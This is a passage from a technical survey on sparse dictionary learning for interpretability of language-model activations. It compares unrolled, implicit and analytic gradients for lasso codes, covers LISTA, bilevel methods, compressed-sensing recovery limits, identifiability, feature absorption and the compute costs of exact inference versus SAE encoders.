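The loop approximates the linear solve if the solver has already converged. The sum of the successive vectors a, multiplied by η, then approaches β, so truncated backpropagation replaces M⁻¹ with the first K terms of a series. This series converges slowly when active atoms are nearly dependent. For the earlier pair with inner product 0.99, M⁻¹ amplifies differences by 100, and the loop needs about 900 rounds to come within one percent of that. Twenty rounds amplify them by only about 10. Stopping there damps the badly determined directions about as much as λ₂ = 0.1 did, without changing the code.

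### How fast the error falls

Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, compared the analytic, unrolled and implicit gradients when the outer loss is the inner objective itself. For a smooth inner problem, they showed that the analytic gradient's error is proportional to the code's error, while the implicit gradient's error is proportional to the square of the code's error. For gradient descent on a strongly convex problem, where the code's error shrinks like κ^N for some κ below 1, the unrolled gradient's error shrinks like Nκ^(2N), which is nearly the square of the code's error.

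A one-dimensional case shows where the square comes from. Let the dictionary be a single number d, currently 1, with x = 1 and λ = 0.1. The exact code is 0.9 and the true gradient is −0.09. With η = 0.5, each step halves the code error. The inner objective is flat at its minimum, so at z_N it exceeds the minimum by only half the squared code error. Unrolling differentiates the loss at z_N exactly, so its gradient error is the derivative of that excess, which is a squared quantity. The factor N appears because κ also depends on d.

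| Steps N | Code error | Analytic gradient error | Unrolled gradient error | Implicit gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.158 | 0.383 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.0078 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.000015 | 0.0000008 |

After one step, the analytic gradient is the most accurate of the three, but by the tenth, unrolling is almost 50 times more accurate. This comparison gives each method the same number of steps, but unrolling also needs time for backpropagation. If that doubles its running time, the analytic method can run 20 steps in the time unrolling needs for 10, and its error is 0.0000007, about 22 times smaller than unrolling's.

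Ablin and colleagues make this argument more generally. When the solver converges at a geometric rate and backpropagation at least doubles the computation time, they recommend spending the extra time on more solver steps and using the analytic gradient. In a test on averaging probability distributions, unrolling gave a smaller error for a given number of inner steps, but the analytic gradient reached a given accuracy sooner. Unrolling is worth the extra time when the solver converges slowly, for example when it uses noisy gradients with shrinking step sizes.

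They also show that the squared rate holds only when the outer loss is the inner objective. For any other outer loss, the analytic gradient stays wrong however long the solver runs. The unrolled and implicit gradients approach the right value, but their errors are proportional to the code error rather than to its square. Bilevel training with a different outer loss therefore needs more accurate codes than ordinary dictionary learning does.

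The required gradient accuracy depends on the outer optimizer. For a strongly convex outer problem, gradient descent with a gradient error of size Δ can end up with an excess loss of order Δ². Ablin and colleagues point out that when training uses random samples, reducing Δ far below the sampling noise doesn't help. Systematic gradient error still matters in long runs, though, because in their bound smaller outer steps reduce the contribution of the noise but not of this error. Dictionary learning is not convex, so these bounds are only a rough guide.

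### Before the solver finds the support

The lasso does not satisfy the smoothness assumption, because its penalty has a corner at zero. Once ISTA has settled on the support of the exact code, the problem restricted to those atoms is smooth and the rates above apply. Before that, unrolling differentiates through ISTA steps that use the wrong atoms.

With the two-atom dictionary and the input (1, 0), the exact code uses only d₁, but ISTA keeps d₂ active until the eighth step. The true derivative of the code with respect to the first coordinate of d₂ is zero, because the exact code does not use d₂. Unrolling gives a derivative for z₂ of 0.625 after one step, about 0.3 from the second step to the seventh, and zero at the eighth. By then the error has spread to z₁, whose computed derivative is −0.20 and shrinks by a factor of 0.375 per step from there. If we start differentiating only after the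 eighth step, the derivative is correct at once.

Malézieux and colleagues proved a bound on the Jacobian's error with the same structure, for iterates whose support contains all the correct atoms and possibly some wrong ones. In the bound, each step multiplies the old error by 1 − μ/L, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of D_SᵀD_S for the currently active atoms S, and L is the largest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix for the correct atoms. Each step also adds a new error. Part of it comes from the code's inaccuracy and fades as the solver converges. The rest comes from the wrong atoms and may not fade while any of them are active. If more atoms are active than the data has dimensions, μ is zero, so under the bound errors can accumulate without shrinking.

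A test used a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 30 dimensions, with each atom active in a sample with probability 0.3. With noisy data and a perturbed dictionary, it compared the Jacobian after N steps of ISTA with that of a code from 10,000 steps. Of 50 samples, 40 percent had unstable Jacobians, whose error grew during part of the run. Truncated backpropagation improved the unstable cases.

The derivative's error can grow even when the objective has no corners. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) analyses smooth solvers that shrink the code error by a factor ρ per step. Its bound on the derivative's error after k steps contains a term proportional to kρ^(k−1), because the code errors of all earlier steps carry over into each derivative step. With ρ = 0.99, this term grows for about 100 steps and reaches 37 times its initial size before it declines. Skipping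 the first T steps when differentiating multiplies the term by ρ^T. The time saved can be used to run more solver steps. If differentiating a step takes three times as long as running it, the time needed to run and differentiate 500 steps is also enough to run 800 and differentiate the last 400.

Mehmood and colleagues also recommend warm starts, where the solver begins from the code it found for the same input with the previous dictionary. This avoids most of the bad early steps without requiring a choice of T. In dictionary learning, warm starts require storing a code for every input, and they don't help with inputs used only once in training.

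The instability goes away in the long run. Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter (2022), in *Automatic differentiation of nonsmooth iterative algorithms*, proved that the derivatives of ISTA's steps converge to the derivative of the exact code for almost all parameter values, provided the lasso solution satisfies a condition slightly stronger than uniqueness. Momentum can prevent this convergence. They constructed a one-dimensional problem with a kink in its gradient, on which the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent with momentum, converges while its computed derivatives grow without limit. In their demonstration, the method sits exactly at the kink and the software switches between two equally valid derivatives there. FISTA also uses momentum but is a different algorithm, so the counterexample is a reason for caution but doesn't show that FISTA's derivatives diverge.

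### Good dictionaries from unfinished codes

Training depends more on the gradient's direction than on its exact size, and averages the gradient over many inputs. Malézieux and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between each estimated gradient and the true one, using FISTA, for 1,000 synthetic samples and for 1,000 patches of 10 by 10 pixels from a noisy photograph, with 128 other patches as the dictionary. On the photograph, unrolling reduced the analytic gradient's misalignment by up to 20 percent, for instance by raising a cosine of 0.90 to 0.92, as long as the solver took no more than about 50 steps. The advantage was largest when they backpropagated through only a few steps. With deep backpropagation and more solver steps, unrolling became unstable and did worse than the analytic gradient, then matched it again once the solver had found the support.

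The squared rates hold only on the correct support, so they don't fully explain the early advantage. Malézieux and colleagues list the good performance of the first iterations as an open question.

They then trained whole dictionaries on data generated from 50 random dictionaries of the same size as before, starting each time from a perturbed copy of the true one. They scored each result by the average absolute correlation between learned and true atoms after the best one-to-one matching. About 40 solver steps were enough for a good score, even though the loss was still far from its optimum. With fewer than 50 steps, unrolling recovered the dictionary better than alternating minimization. With more, the two did equally well and alternating minimization was faster, since each unrolled gradient step took 1.5 times as long on average.

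The dictionary can be good even when the loss is poor, because the loss at z_N includes errors from both the dictionary and the unfinished code. The code's errors are harmless if one solves for the codes again, accurately, after training. Malézieux and colleagues also proved that the lowest loss attainable with N steps of FISTA is within order 1/N² of the lowest loss attainable with exact codes, although gradient descent may not find either.

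This is evidence against requiring high-precision codes during training. It is much weaker evidence for one-pass encoders, because forty steps of FISTA include forty rounds of feedback between overlapping atoms and a standard SAE encoder has none. Another limitation is that the data followed the sparse model exactly. The head start is a smaller concern, because training from random dictionaries also reached a score of 0.95 in another experiment, with 100 atoms in 50 dimensions, 100,000 samples and 30 unrolled steps.

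The method also gave sensible results on real recordings. Malézieux and colleagues applied 30 unrolled steps to six minutes of magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field with sensors around the head. The true atoms are unknown, so they compared their results with 12 important patterns from an established solver and found an average correlation of 80 to 90 percent in the best configurations. The number of steps needed also depends on λ. Unrolling helps more when λ is small, because FISTA then converges slowly, and is unnecessary when λ is large and FISTA converges quickly.

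### The lasso gradient and the true dictionary

So far the target has been the gradient at the exact lasso code. Recovering the atoms that generated the data requires a different target, because the lasso shrinks every coefficient. In *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, Tolooshams and Ba (2021) studied both targets. They assumed data of the form x = D*z*, with a true dictionary D* and a true sparse code z*, and compared three gradients: the analytic gradient, the unrolled gradient of the full lasso objective, and the unrolled gradient of the squared error alone.

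The first two converge to the lasso gradient at the rates Ablin and colleagues found. The squared-error version does not converge to it, since its bound keeps a term proportional to λ. But it has the smaller bound of the two unrolled gradients as an estimate of the direction toward D*. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that it is always better.

The implicit formula makes the reason visible. Suppose the dictionary is already correct, there is no noise, and the exact lasso code has the right support and signs. The right gradient is then zero. The lasso gradient for one input is

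−λD_ΛM⁻¹s zᵀ

while the implicit gradient of the squared error is

−λ²D_ΛM⁻¹s(M⁻¹s)ᵀ on the active atoms.

When λ is small, the second pushes the dictionary away from the true one much less than the first does. In the two-atom example, its push was a ninth as large. This benefit comes from differentiating through the code, so computing more exact codes in alternating minimization would not provide it.

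Experiments agree with the bounds. With 1,500 atoms in 1,000 dimensions and 20 active atoms per sample, training with the squared-error gradient ended closer to the true dictionary D* than standard lasso-based alternating minimization, but did not reach it. When Tolooshams and Ba also lowered λ from step to step inside the solver, which removes the shrinkage from the code itself, training converged to D*.

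They also tested the gradients on photographs, training on 432 noisy images and measuring how well the network denoised 68 others. The unrolled lasso gradient was unstable and failed. The squared-error gradient was stable and beat the analytic one at all four values of λ, though the difference was modest. Its best signal-to-noise ratio was 25.63 decibels, compared with 25.25 for the analytic gradient.

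Tolooshams and Ba also give conditions under which the instability never arises. Suppose the dictionary is already close to the true one, its atoms overlap little, and the number of active atoms is below the square root of the dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Then, with high probability, the first ISTA step finds the correct support. With suitable thresholds and step sizes, later steps keep that support, so the fast rates hold from the start. These conditions are demanding, and training from random atoms will not meet them at first.

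### LISTA: learning the solver's weights

In all these methods the solver's steps contain the dictionary and nothing else that training can adjust. Gregor and LeCun's LISTA relaxes this. One layer computes

z_{n+1} = S_θ(W₁x + W₂z_n)

With W₁ = ηDᵀ, W₂ = I − ηDᵀD and θ = ηλ, this is an ISTA step. LISTA instead learns W₁, W₂ and θ by backpropagation. Gregor and LeCun trained it to reproduce a slow solver's codes for a known dictionary. One can also train it on the lasso objective without solved examples, or on pairs of measurements and true sparse signals, as *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) describes.

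The network is faster than ISTA but may be less general, because ISTA converges for every input, whereas the learned weights suit data similar to their training data. In 2018, Chen and colleagues derived conditions that the weights must meet for LISTA to work for all sparse signals, and proved that such a network can converge at a geometric rate. Moreau and Bruna had shown a year earlier that the acceleration depends on whether the matrix DᵀD can be factorized suitably.

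The size of W₂ is another problem. It has one row and one column per atom, so it would have about 17 billion entries for a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, the largest that Bricken and colleagues used. Unrolled dictionary learning avoids this by computing W₁ and W₂ from D, so the dictionary is the only unknown. A compromise is to learn one step size per layer as well. Malézieux and colleagues do this only after the dictionary has converged with fixed steps, because unsupervised training with too much freedom can give poor results.

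Separate encoder weights also change which problem the code solves. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, write dictionary learning as a bilevel problem whose inner objective can have its own parameters. The encoder then need not minimize the lasso objective for the decoder's dictionary. Adding layers with free weights can narrow the amortization gap but may not close it.

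### General methods for bilevel problems

When the outer loss differs from the inner objective, one can also use general bilevel methods. Researchers developed many of them for problems such as tuning the settings of a neural network, where the inner problem is so large that solving a linear system with its second derivatives takes too much computation. The outer optimizer is often a stochastic method such as Adam, run on random subsets of the data, as *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes for image reconstruction.

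Penalty methods avoid second derivatives. Write F(z, D) for the lasso objective and ℓ(z) for the outer loss. For each input, such a method keeps two codes. The code v minimizes F alone, and the code z minimizes F + ℓ/σ, where σ is a large number. The gradient estimate is σ times the difference between two analytic gradients:

σ[(x − Dv)vᵀ − (x − Dz)zᵀ]

If the support stays the same, z differs from v by about −β/σ for large σ, so this expression approaches the implicit gradient without forming M. In the two-atom example with the outer loss ½(z₁ − 1)², the top left entry of the gradient was 0.1777, and the penalty estimate is 0.1761 with σ = 10 and 0.1779 with σ = 100.

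However, σ also multiplies the errors in the codes. With σ = 100, an error of 0.001 in v₁ changes that entry by 0.046, a quarter of its value. So a method that avoids the linear solve needs more accurate codes.

Stochastic versions face the same difficulty, with sampling noise in place of solver error. *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity* (2025) summarizes known bounds on the number of gradient evaluations needed to find a point where the outer gradient is no larger than ε. The bounds are of order ε⁻² without noise, ε⁻⁴ if only one level is noisy, and ε⁻⁶ if both are. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reaches the ε⁻⁶ rate with a small fixed batch and one update per iteration for each of the two inner problems, whereas earlier methods needed nested loops or large batches. A projection keeps the two inner solutions from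 moving too far apart. Under a stronger smoothness assumption, the rate improves to ε⁻⁴.

### Whether the assumptions hold for the lasso

Such guarantees usually require the inner problem to be smooth and strongly convex. The lasso is not smooth, and with more atoms than dimensions it is not strongly convex either. According to *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026), the outer objective can be discontinuous and may have no stationary points when the inner problem is merely convex.

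This can happen in dictionary learning when two atoms are nearly identical. For example, let d₂ = (1, 0) and let d₁ also have length 1 but be tilted from d₂ by a tiny angle. The input is (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.1. If d₁ tilts toward the input, the exact code is about (0.9, 0). If it tilts away, the code is (0, 0.9). The outer loss ½(z₁ − 1)² therefore jumps between 0.005 and 0.5 as the angle passes through zero. No gradient method can account for this jump, however exactly it solves the inner problem. The reconstruction hardly changes, so a loss that depends only on the reconstruction would hardly change either.

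The elastic net's squared penalty makes the inner problem strongly convex and removes the jump, but the corner at zero remains. If the codes are nonnegative, a constraint can replace the corner. The ℓ1 penalty is then λ times the sum of the coefficients, and the inner problem is a smooth quadratic subject to z ≥ 0. *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity* studies bilevel problems with linear constraints of this kind. The outer objective still has kinks, so the guarantees are for a weaker goal, which is to find a point where some average of the gradients within radius δ has norm at most ε. Kornowski and colleagues gave a first-order method in 2024 that does this with on the order of δ⁻¹ε⁻⁴ oracle calls.

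Several recent methods start from a nonsmooth inner problem. *Alternating Gradient-Type Algorithm for Bilevel Optimization with Inexact Lower-Level Solutions* (2024) gives the lasso as an example. It uses the Moreau envelope, which for a given z is the minimum of F(v, D) + ‖v − z‖²/(2γ) over all codes v. A code z is exact when F(z, D) equals this envelope, so the difference between them can serve as a penalty. The squared term gives the minimization over v a unique solution even when the lasso has several, and the method tolerates approximate solutions. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) regularizes the inner problem with Moreau envelopes and studies how the solutions and their derivatives behave as the regularization shrinks to zero.

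*Bi-ZOL* (2026) does not use derivatives of the inner solution. It only requires the solution to be unique and to change at a bounded rate with the outer variables, and the elastic net's code meets both conditions. But derivative-free estimates generally get noisier as the number of outer variables grows, and a dictionary for a language model has millions of entries. *Constrained Variable Projection for Structured Problems* (2026) keeps the inner problem smooth by putting a squared penalty on the codes and limiting the sum of the absolute values of the dictionary's entries. The codes then have a closed-form solution, but they are dense, which makes the method unsuitable for finding the few atoms an input uses.

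There is less reason to use these general methods for sparse codes than for other bilevel problems. The inner problem splits into a small separate problem for each input, and the linear system for β is only as large as the support, often a few dozen equations. Single-loop methods improve their inner solution a little at each outer step, so they would have to store one or two codes for every input and return to each input many times. With billions of activation vectors, it is simpler to run a solver for a few dozen steps on each new batch and discard the codes.

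## Proofs about what encoders and exact inference can recover

Suppose again that activations have the form x = D\*z\*, where D\* is the true dictionary and z\* is the true sparse code. Exact inference has a provable advantage in recovering z\* from x when D\* is known. Its advantage in recovering D\* from activations alone is much less certain.

### Unique codes and the number of dimensions

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, answers the question about codes. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, produce the same activation. The dictionary then maps their difference to zero, and this difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. So codes are unique if no set of 2k atoms is linearly dependent. The restricted isometry property (RIP) is a stronger condition that also limits the effect of noise. A dictionary has it with constant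 δ < 1 if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. Every set of 2k atoms must therefore be fairly close to perpendicular.

Candès proved in 2008 that if δ is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, the true code is the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all codes that reconstruct x, and small noise causes only a small error. This code is the limit of the lasso solution as λ goes to zero. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) contrasts this guarantee, which covers every support at once, with linear readouts, which suffer from interference. The condition is strict enough to exclude some dictionaries whose codes are unique. For example, two atoms with inner product 0.6 have δ = 0.6.

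Random dictionaries of m atoms in n dimensions satisfy the condition with high probability once n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Sparse optimization then needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

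*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved the bound behind the linear figure. A linear readout has a fixed probe vector for each feature, and the interference from another active feature is proportional to the inner product of that feature's direction with the probe. With k features active, these errors can all have the same sign, so to keep the total below ε each inner product must be below about ε/k. Random directions overlap by about √(log m / n), so they need n to be of order k² log m. No choice of directions and probes does much better, since the paper proves that n must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k). The same lower bound holds if each probe has a bias and an activation function, as a unit in an SAE encoder does, and only has to detect whether a feature is present.

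Both figures set unknown constants to 1, so they illustrate how the requirements scale but do not predict what a given layer can hold. With these numbers, the lower bound applies only to errors above 2.2, which exceeds the width of the features' range (−1 to 1). The figure of 920 is no more reliable, because a standard estimate for random matrices implies that a typical set of 200 random atoms needs about 5,600 dimensions to meet Candès's condition. Recovery can work in fewer dimensions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

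Elhage and colleagues used the compressed-sensing bound as an upper limit on superposition. If each of m features is active with a fixed probability p, about pm features are active at once, and the layer's width n must be at least of order mp log(1/p). For a given p, the number of features a layer can hold is therefore proportional to its width, although the bound had at first seemed to allow exponentially many.

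### Why one pass leaves a gap

An SAE encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when each code is unique. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity must have an amortization gap. The theorem assumes that there are more features than dimensions and that any combination of up to k features can occur, with k at least 2. It holds even when the dictionary satisfies the RIP, which would allow a better method to recover every code.

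The proof compares ranks. Suppose the features are nonnegative, and let V_ij be the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the encoder's value for feature i before the ReLU. The matrix V is the encoder's weights multiplied by the true dictionary, so its rank is at most n, the dimension of the encoder's input.

1. When feature i is active alone, encoder unit i must output its strength, so V_ii = 1.
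2. When feature j is active alone, unit i must output zero. Any V_ij ≤ 0 achieves this, because the ReLU removes negative values.
3. When both are active, unit i must still output the strength of feature i. But its value is now that strength plus V_ij times the strength of feature j, so V_ij must be zero.
4. Every pair can occur, so V is the identity matrix, whose rank is the number of features m. This contradicts the limit of n.

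If only one feature is active at a time, the argument stops at step 2 and recovery can be perfect, as with the two features stored in a single number. Adding a bias does not avoid step 3, because the output must be right at every strength, which forces the bias to zero. JumpReLU and TopK don't help either, because they leave the surviving values unchanged.

The theorem proves that the gap is nonzero but gives no lower bound on its size. It also requires exact recovery of every sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier work by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), which shows that an encoder finds the right support with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts near the true dictionary. These results are compatible with the theorem because an encoder can be right on most inputs and still fail on unusual combinations of features. If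 two features never occur together, step 3 does not apply to that pair. Encoders with several rounds of feedback, such as LISTA, are not subject to the rank limit.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover all features, with a unique solution, when sparsity is so extreme that nearly every input has at most one active feature. When sparsity is less extreme, features can shrink or vanish. The recovery theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover a layer with many times more features than dimensions.

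Overlap between the atoms of just two features can be enough to prevent a one-pass encoder from computing the ideal output. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves this for two features that are independently present or absent, with overlapping atoms d₁ and d₂ and Gaussian noise in the activation x. The ideal output for the first feature is the probability that it is present, given x. No function of a single projection of x equals this probability for every x. The evidence for the first feature grows fastest along d₁ when the second is clearly present or clearly absent, but in a direction tilted away from d₂ when the second is in doubt. A single projection has one fixed direction, so it cannot match both. An exact lasso code does not equal this probability either, so the proposition does not show that the lasso does better.

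### The error in exact lasso codes

Exact lasso codes have an error of their own, the shrinkage that the penalty causes. If the solver finds the right support and signs and there is no noise, substituting x = D\*z\* into the formula for the exact code gives

z_Λ = z\*_Λ − λM⁻¹s

In the two-atom example, the coefficients that reconstruct (1, 0.5) perfectly are (0.625, 0.625), so the exact lasso coefficients of 0.5625 are 10 percent too small. If the inner product between the atoms were −0.6 instead of 0.6, the same penalty would reduce each coefficient by 0.25.

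Once the lasso has found the support, solving ordinary least squares on it removes this error but doesn't recover weak features that the penalty pushed out of the support. If this correction is made only at test time, it also doesn't undo the effect of shrinkage on the dictionary during training.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Sparsity makes it possible to identify an unknown dictionary. Without sparsity, one could multiply D\* by any invertible matrix and the codes by its inverse without changing the data. Even with sparsity, the order and signs of the atoms remain arbitrary. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which these are the only ambiguities.

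Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a version that researchers can partly check on trained SAEs. The full RIP concerns every set of 2k atoms, which is far too many to test. Their theorem requires it only for unions of two supports that actually occur in the data. It also requires that

- both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with small error;
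- supports vary enough that no two atoms always occur together;
- the coefficients on each support vary in all directions.

Two SAEs trained separately on the same data then have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and the differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

Two encoders can share a dictionary and still produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, given any continuous sparse encoder, there is another encoder that reconstructs equally well but uses different supports. An exact elastic-net solver avoids this ambiguity because its codes are unique for a given dictionary. However, small differences between two trained dictionaries can still change the codes a lot if active atoms are nearly dependent.

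*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves limits on how sparsely other dictionaries can describe the same activations. Suppose the true dictionary has m atoms, uses at most k per input and satisfies the lower half of the RIP, and the data contain a rich set of codes on every support. Then a comparable dictionary that fits the data perfectly cannot use fewer than k atoms per input, and any with fewer than m atoms must use at least 2k on some inputs. The paper compares this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save a word by naming the pair, but would then need two words to describe a tree on its own.

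### Spurious minima

These theorems describe dictionaries that already fit well, and training may never reach one. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied where training with a one-layer encoder can get stuck. They approximate the loss by treating each feature as occurring alone. As long as each unit keeps responding to the same features, this approximate loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but not in both together. A partial minimum is a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss.

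Tang and colleagues' smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two units. The first unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5). The second never activates and gets no gradient. They proved that if an encoder can divide the features among the units so that some unit responds to several features, then a partial minimum with positive loss exists for that division.

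Training with exact codes would not get stuck in this particular trap. Let the first atom point along (1, 1), let the second have length 1, and let λ = 0.1. With only the first atom active, the input (1, 0) leaves a residual of about (0.57, −0.43), and the input (0, 1) leaves about (−0.43, 0.57). Almost any second atom has an inner product above λ with one of these residuals, so the solver activates it and training starts to update it. The exceptions are copies of the first atom and directions within about 16 degrees of its opposite. In the SAE, the second unit was inactive because of its encoder weights, which an exact solver does not have.

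Tang and colleagues also found zero-loss solutions whose atoms match none of the true features. Their loss contains only reconstruction error. Adding a lasso penalty rules out such solutions for inputs with a single active feature, if there are enough atoms. The sum of absolute coefficients is never less than the length of the reconstruction, and the two are equal only when all the active atoms lie along the reconstruction, so the penalty is lowest when the dictionary has an atom on every feature. But the approximation behind the whole analysis is justified only when an average input has at most one active feature. When several features are active at once, the lasso penalty can be lower for the wrong atoms.

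### Wrong dictionaries that the exact objective favours

The lasso penalty is smaller when one atom replaces two. Suppose every dog adds a unit vector p to the activation, and a labrador also adds a perpendicular unit vector c. Reconstructing a labrador from atoms p and c takes coefficients that add up to 2, but the atom (p + c)/√2 needs only one coefficient of √2, about 1.41. A dictionary with atoms p and (p + c)/√2 therefore has a lower objective than the true dictionary, p and c, and its "dog" atom p is inactive on labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption. If the dictionary instead has an atom for each breed and none for dogs in general, they call it feature splitting.

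Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, assuming exact nonnegative codes and the lasso penalty. One condition applies to each pair of atoms and uses the second atom's coefficient, shifted to have mean zero and rescaled so that "inactive" becomes −1. The negative of the cosine between the atoms must lie within the range this rescaled coefficient takes on inputs where the first atom is inactive. For independent features this range is wide, so their atoms can be at almost any angle to each other. But if the first atom represents "dog" and the second "labrador", the second is always inactive when the first is. The range is then the single value −1, so the cosine must be 1. A broad feature and a narrower one contained in it therefore cannot have distinct atoms in an optimal dictionary.

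With unlimited width, splitting continues until every direction in the data has its own atom, so exact optimization of a very wide dictionary ends in something like clustering. In the two-atom example, adding a third atom along the input (1, 0.5) lowers the objective for that input from 0.119 to 0.107.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that shrinkage causes a similar problem for features with more than one dimension. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, the months of the year form a ring. Two perpendicular atoms can reconstruct every point in the plane of a ring. But the penalty shrinks both coefficients by λ, so a point between the atoms leaves a residual of λ along each. An extra atom halfway between them has an inner product of √2λ with this residual. This is more than λ, so the optimal code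 now includes the extra atom. An atom in any other new direction in the feature's subspace also enters the code for some inputs.

The proof concerns the exact minimum of the inner problem, so a better solver cannot avoid the effect. It assumes a small λ and a single active feature, spread uniformly over a sphere. An extra atom can never raise the exact objective, but it is surprising that one strictly lowers it when the existing atoms already span the feature. In a dictionary of limited width, the extra atom also takes the place of an atom for a missing feature.

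For points on a circle of radius 1, with λ = 0.1 and coefficients of either sign, adding the halfway atom to two perpendicular atoms lowers the average objective from 0.1175 to 0.1086, which gives a rough measure of the incentive to split the ring. An atom for a missing one-dimensional feature of strength 1 lowers the objective by 0.405 each time that feature occurs, about 45 times as much, so splitting the ring is the better use of an atom only if the ring feature is at least 45 times as common as the missing one. A large dictionary may well reach that point, since some concepts in text are thousands of times more common than others.

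The proof does not cover TopK, but a limit on the number of active atoms can force splitting in another way. Reconstructing every point on the same circle to within 0.05 takes 32 atoms if only one may be active, but just two if both may be active. Dalili and Mahdavi proved more generally that whenever the limit is below the feature's dimension, the number of atoms required grows without bound as the allowed error shrinks. Atoms can also mix unrelated concepts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* describes a tradeoff in which the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a fixed sparsity has such atoms.

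Peng and colleagues proved a more hopeful result about hierarchies for an objective that limits the number of active atoms but doesn't penalize the size of the coefficients. Under this objective, a large enough dictionary with near-optimal loss has units that activate on the broad feature and units that activate on each narrower one. They assume that the strengths of the broad and narrow features vary separately, so a single merged atom cannot reconstruct both. The result doesn't conflict with Dorrell's, which relies on the lasso penalty, so whether exact inference keeps "dog" whole depends on which sparse coding problem it solves.

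### Testing the theory on trained networks

Nobody knows a language model's true features, or whether its activations have the form x = D\*z\*. But researchers can measure some of the assumptions and test predictions that follow from them.

Nelson and colleagues measured how close to perpendicular atoms are when they are likely to be active together, using SAEs with 40 active atoms on the 768-dimensional activations of the language model Pythia-160M. For sets of 80 atoms from a standard TopK SAE, the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products had a mean squared distance from 1 of 0.183. Some eigenvalues must therefore be at least 0.43 from 1, so the dictionary fails Candès's condition and the guarantee does not apply. Random atoms also fail the condition, with a largest eigenvalue of about 1.75 for sets of this size, but in synthetic tests with random atoms, codes from separate runs could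 still agree almost perfectly.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms on the training data, but did find violations on French and German text and on code. A dictionary trained with a one-pass encoder can therefore pass a test derived for exact codes. Passing is weak evidence that the dictionary is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

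Peng and colleagues derived predictions from a theorem about dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Such a dictionary still recovers the most common features if the sparsity is set correctly and the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee covers each feature whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, where m is now the size of the small dictionary. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers roughly √m features, or a few hundred for 131,072 atoms, though simulations recovered many more.

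The atoms of a small SAE should then reappear in larger ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the atoms in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE up to 131,072 atoms, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 percent of their atoms, while different datasets mostly shared no principal components. This is good evidence that many atoms reflect stable structure in the activations, but weaker evidence that they are the network's own features, because dictionaries trained on the same objective can also share the distortions it causes. If Dorrell is right about absorption, for example, two perfectly optimized lasso dictionaries could both contain a "dog" atom that is inactive on labradors.

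## Operation counts and running times

Solving for each code takes much more computation than running an encoder. How much more depends on the solver, the size of the dictionary and how often one needs the codes. As an example, we use the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. We calculated the operation counts below from the matrix sizes and did not measure them. We count a multiplication and an addition as two operations and ignore steps that take little computation, such as thresholding.

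### Operations per token

The dictionary D has 2,304 × 16,384 entries, or about 38 million. An SAE encoder multiplies each activation by one matrix of this size, which takes 75 million operations. A FISTA step multiplies by both D and Dᵀ, so it takes twice as many operations.

| Computation | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| SAE encoder pass | 75 million |
| One FISTA step through D and Dᵀ | 151 million |
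| One FISTA step through the stored matrix DᵀD | 537 million |
| 200 FISTA steps through D and Dᵀ | 30 billion |
| Linear system for the implicit gradient, 50 active atoms | 12 million |
| Forward pass of Gemma-2-2B | about 5 billion |

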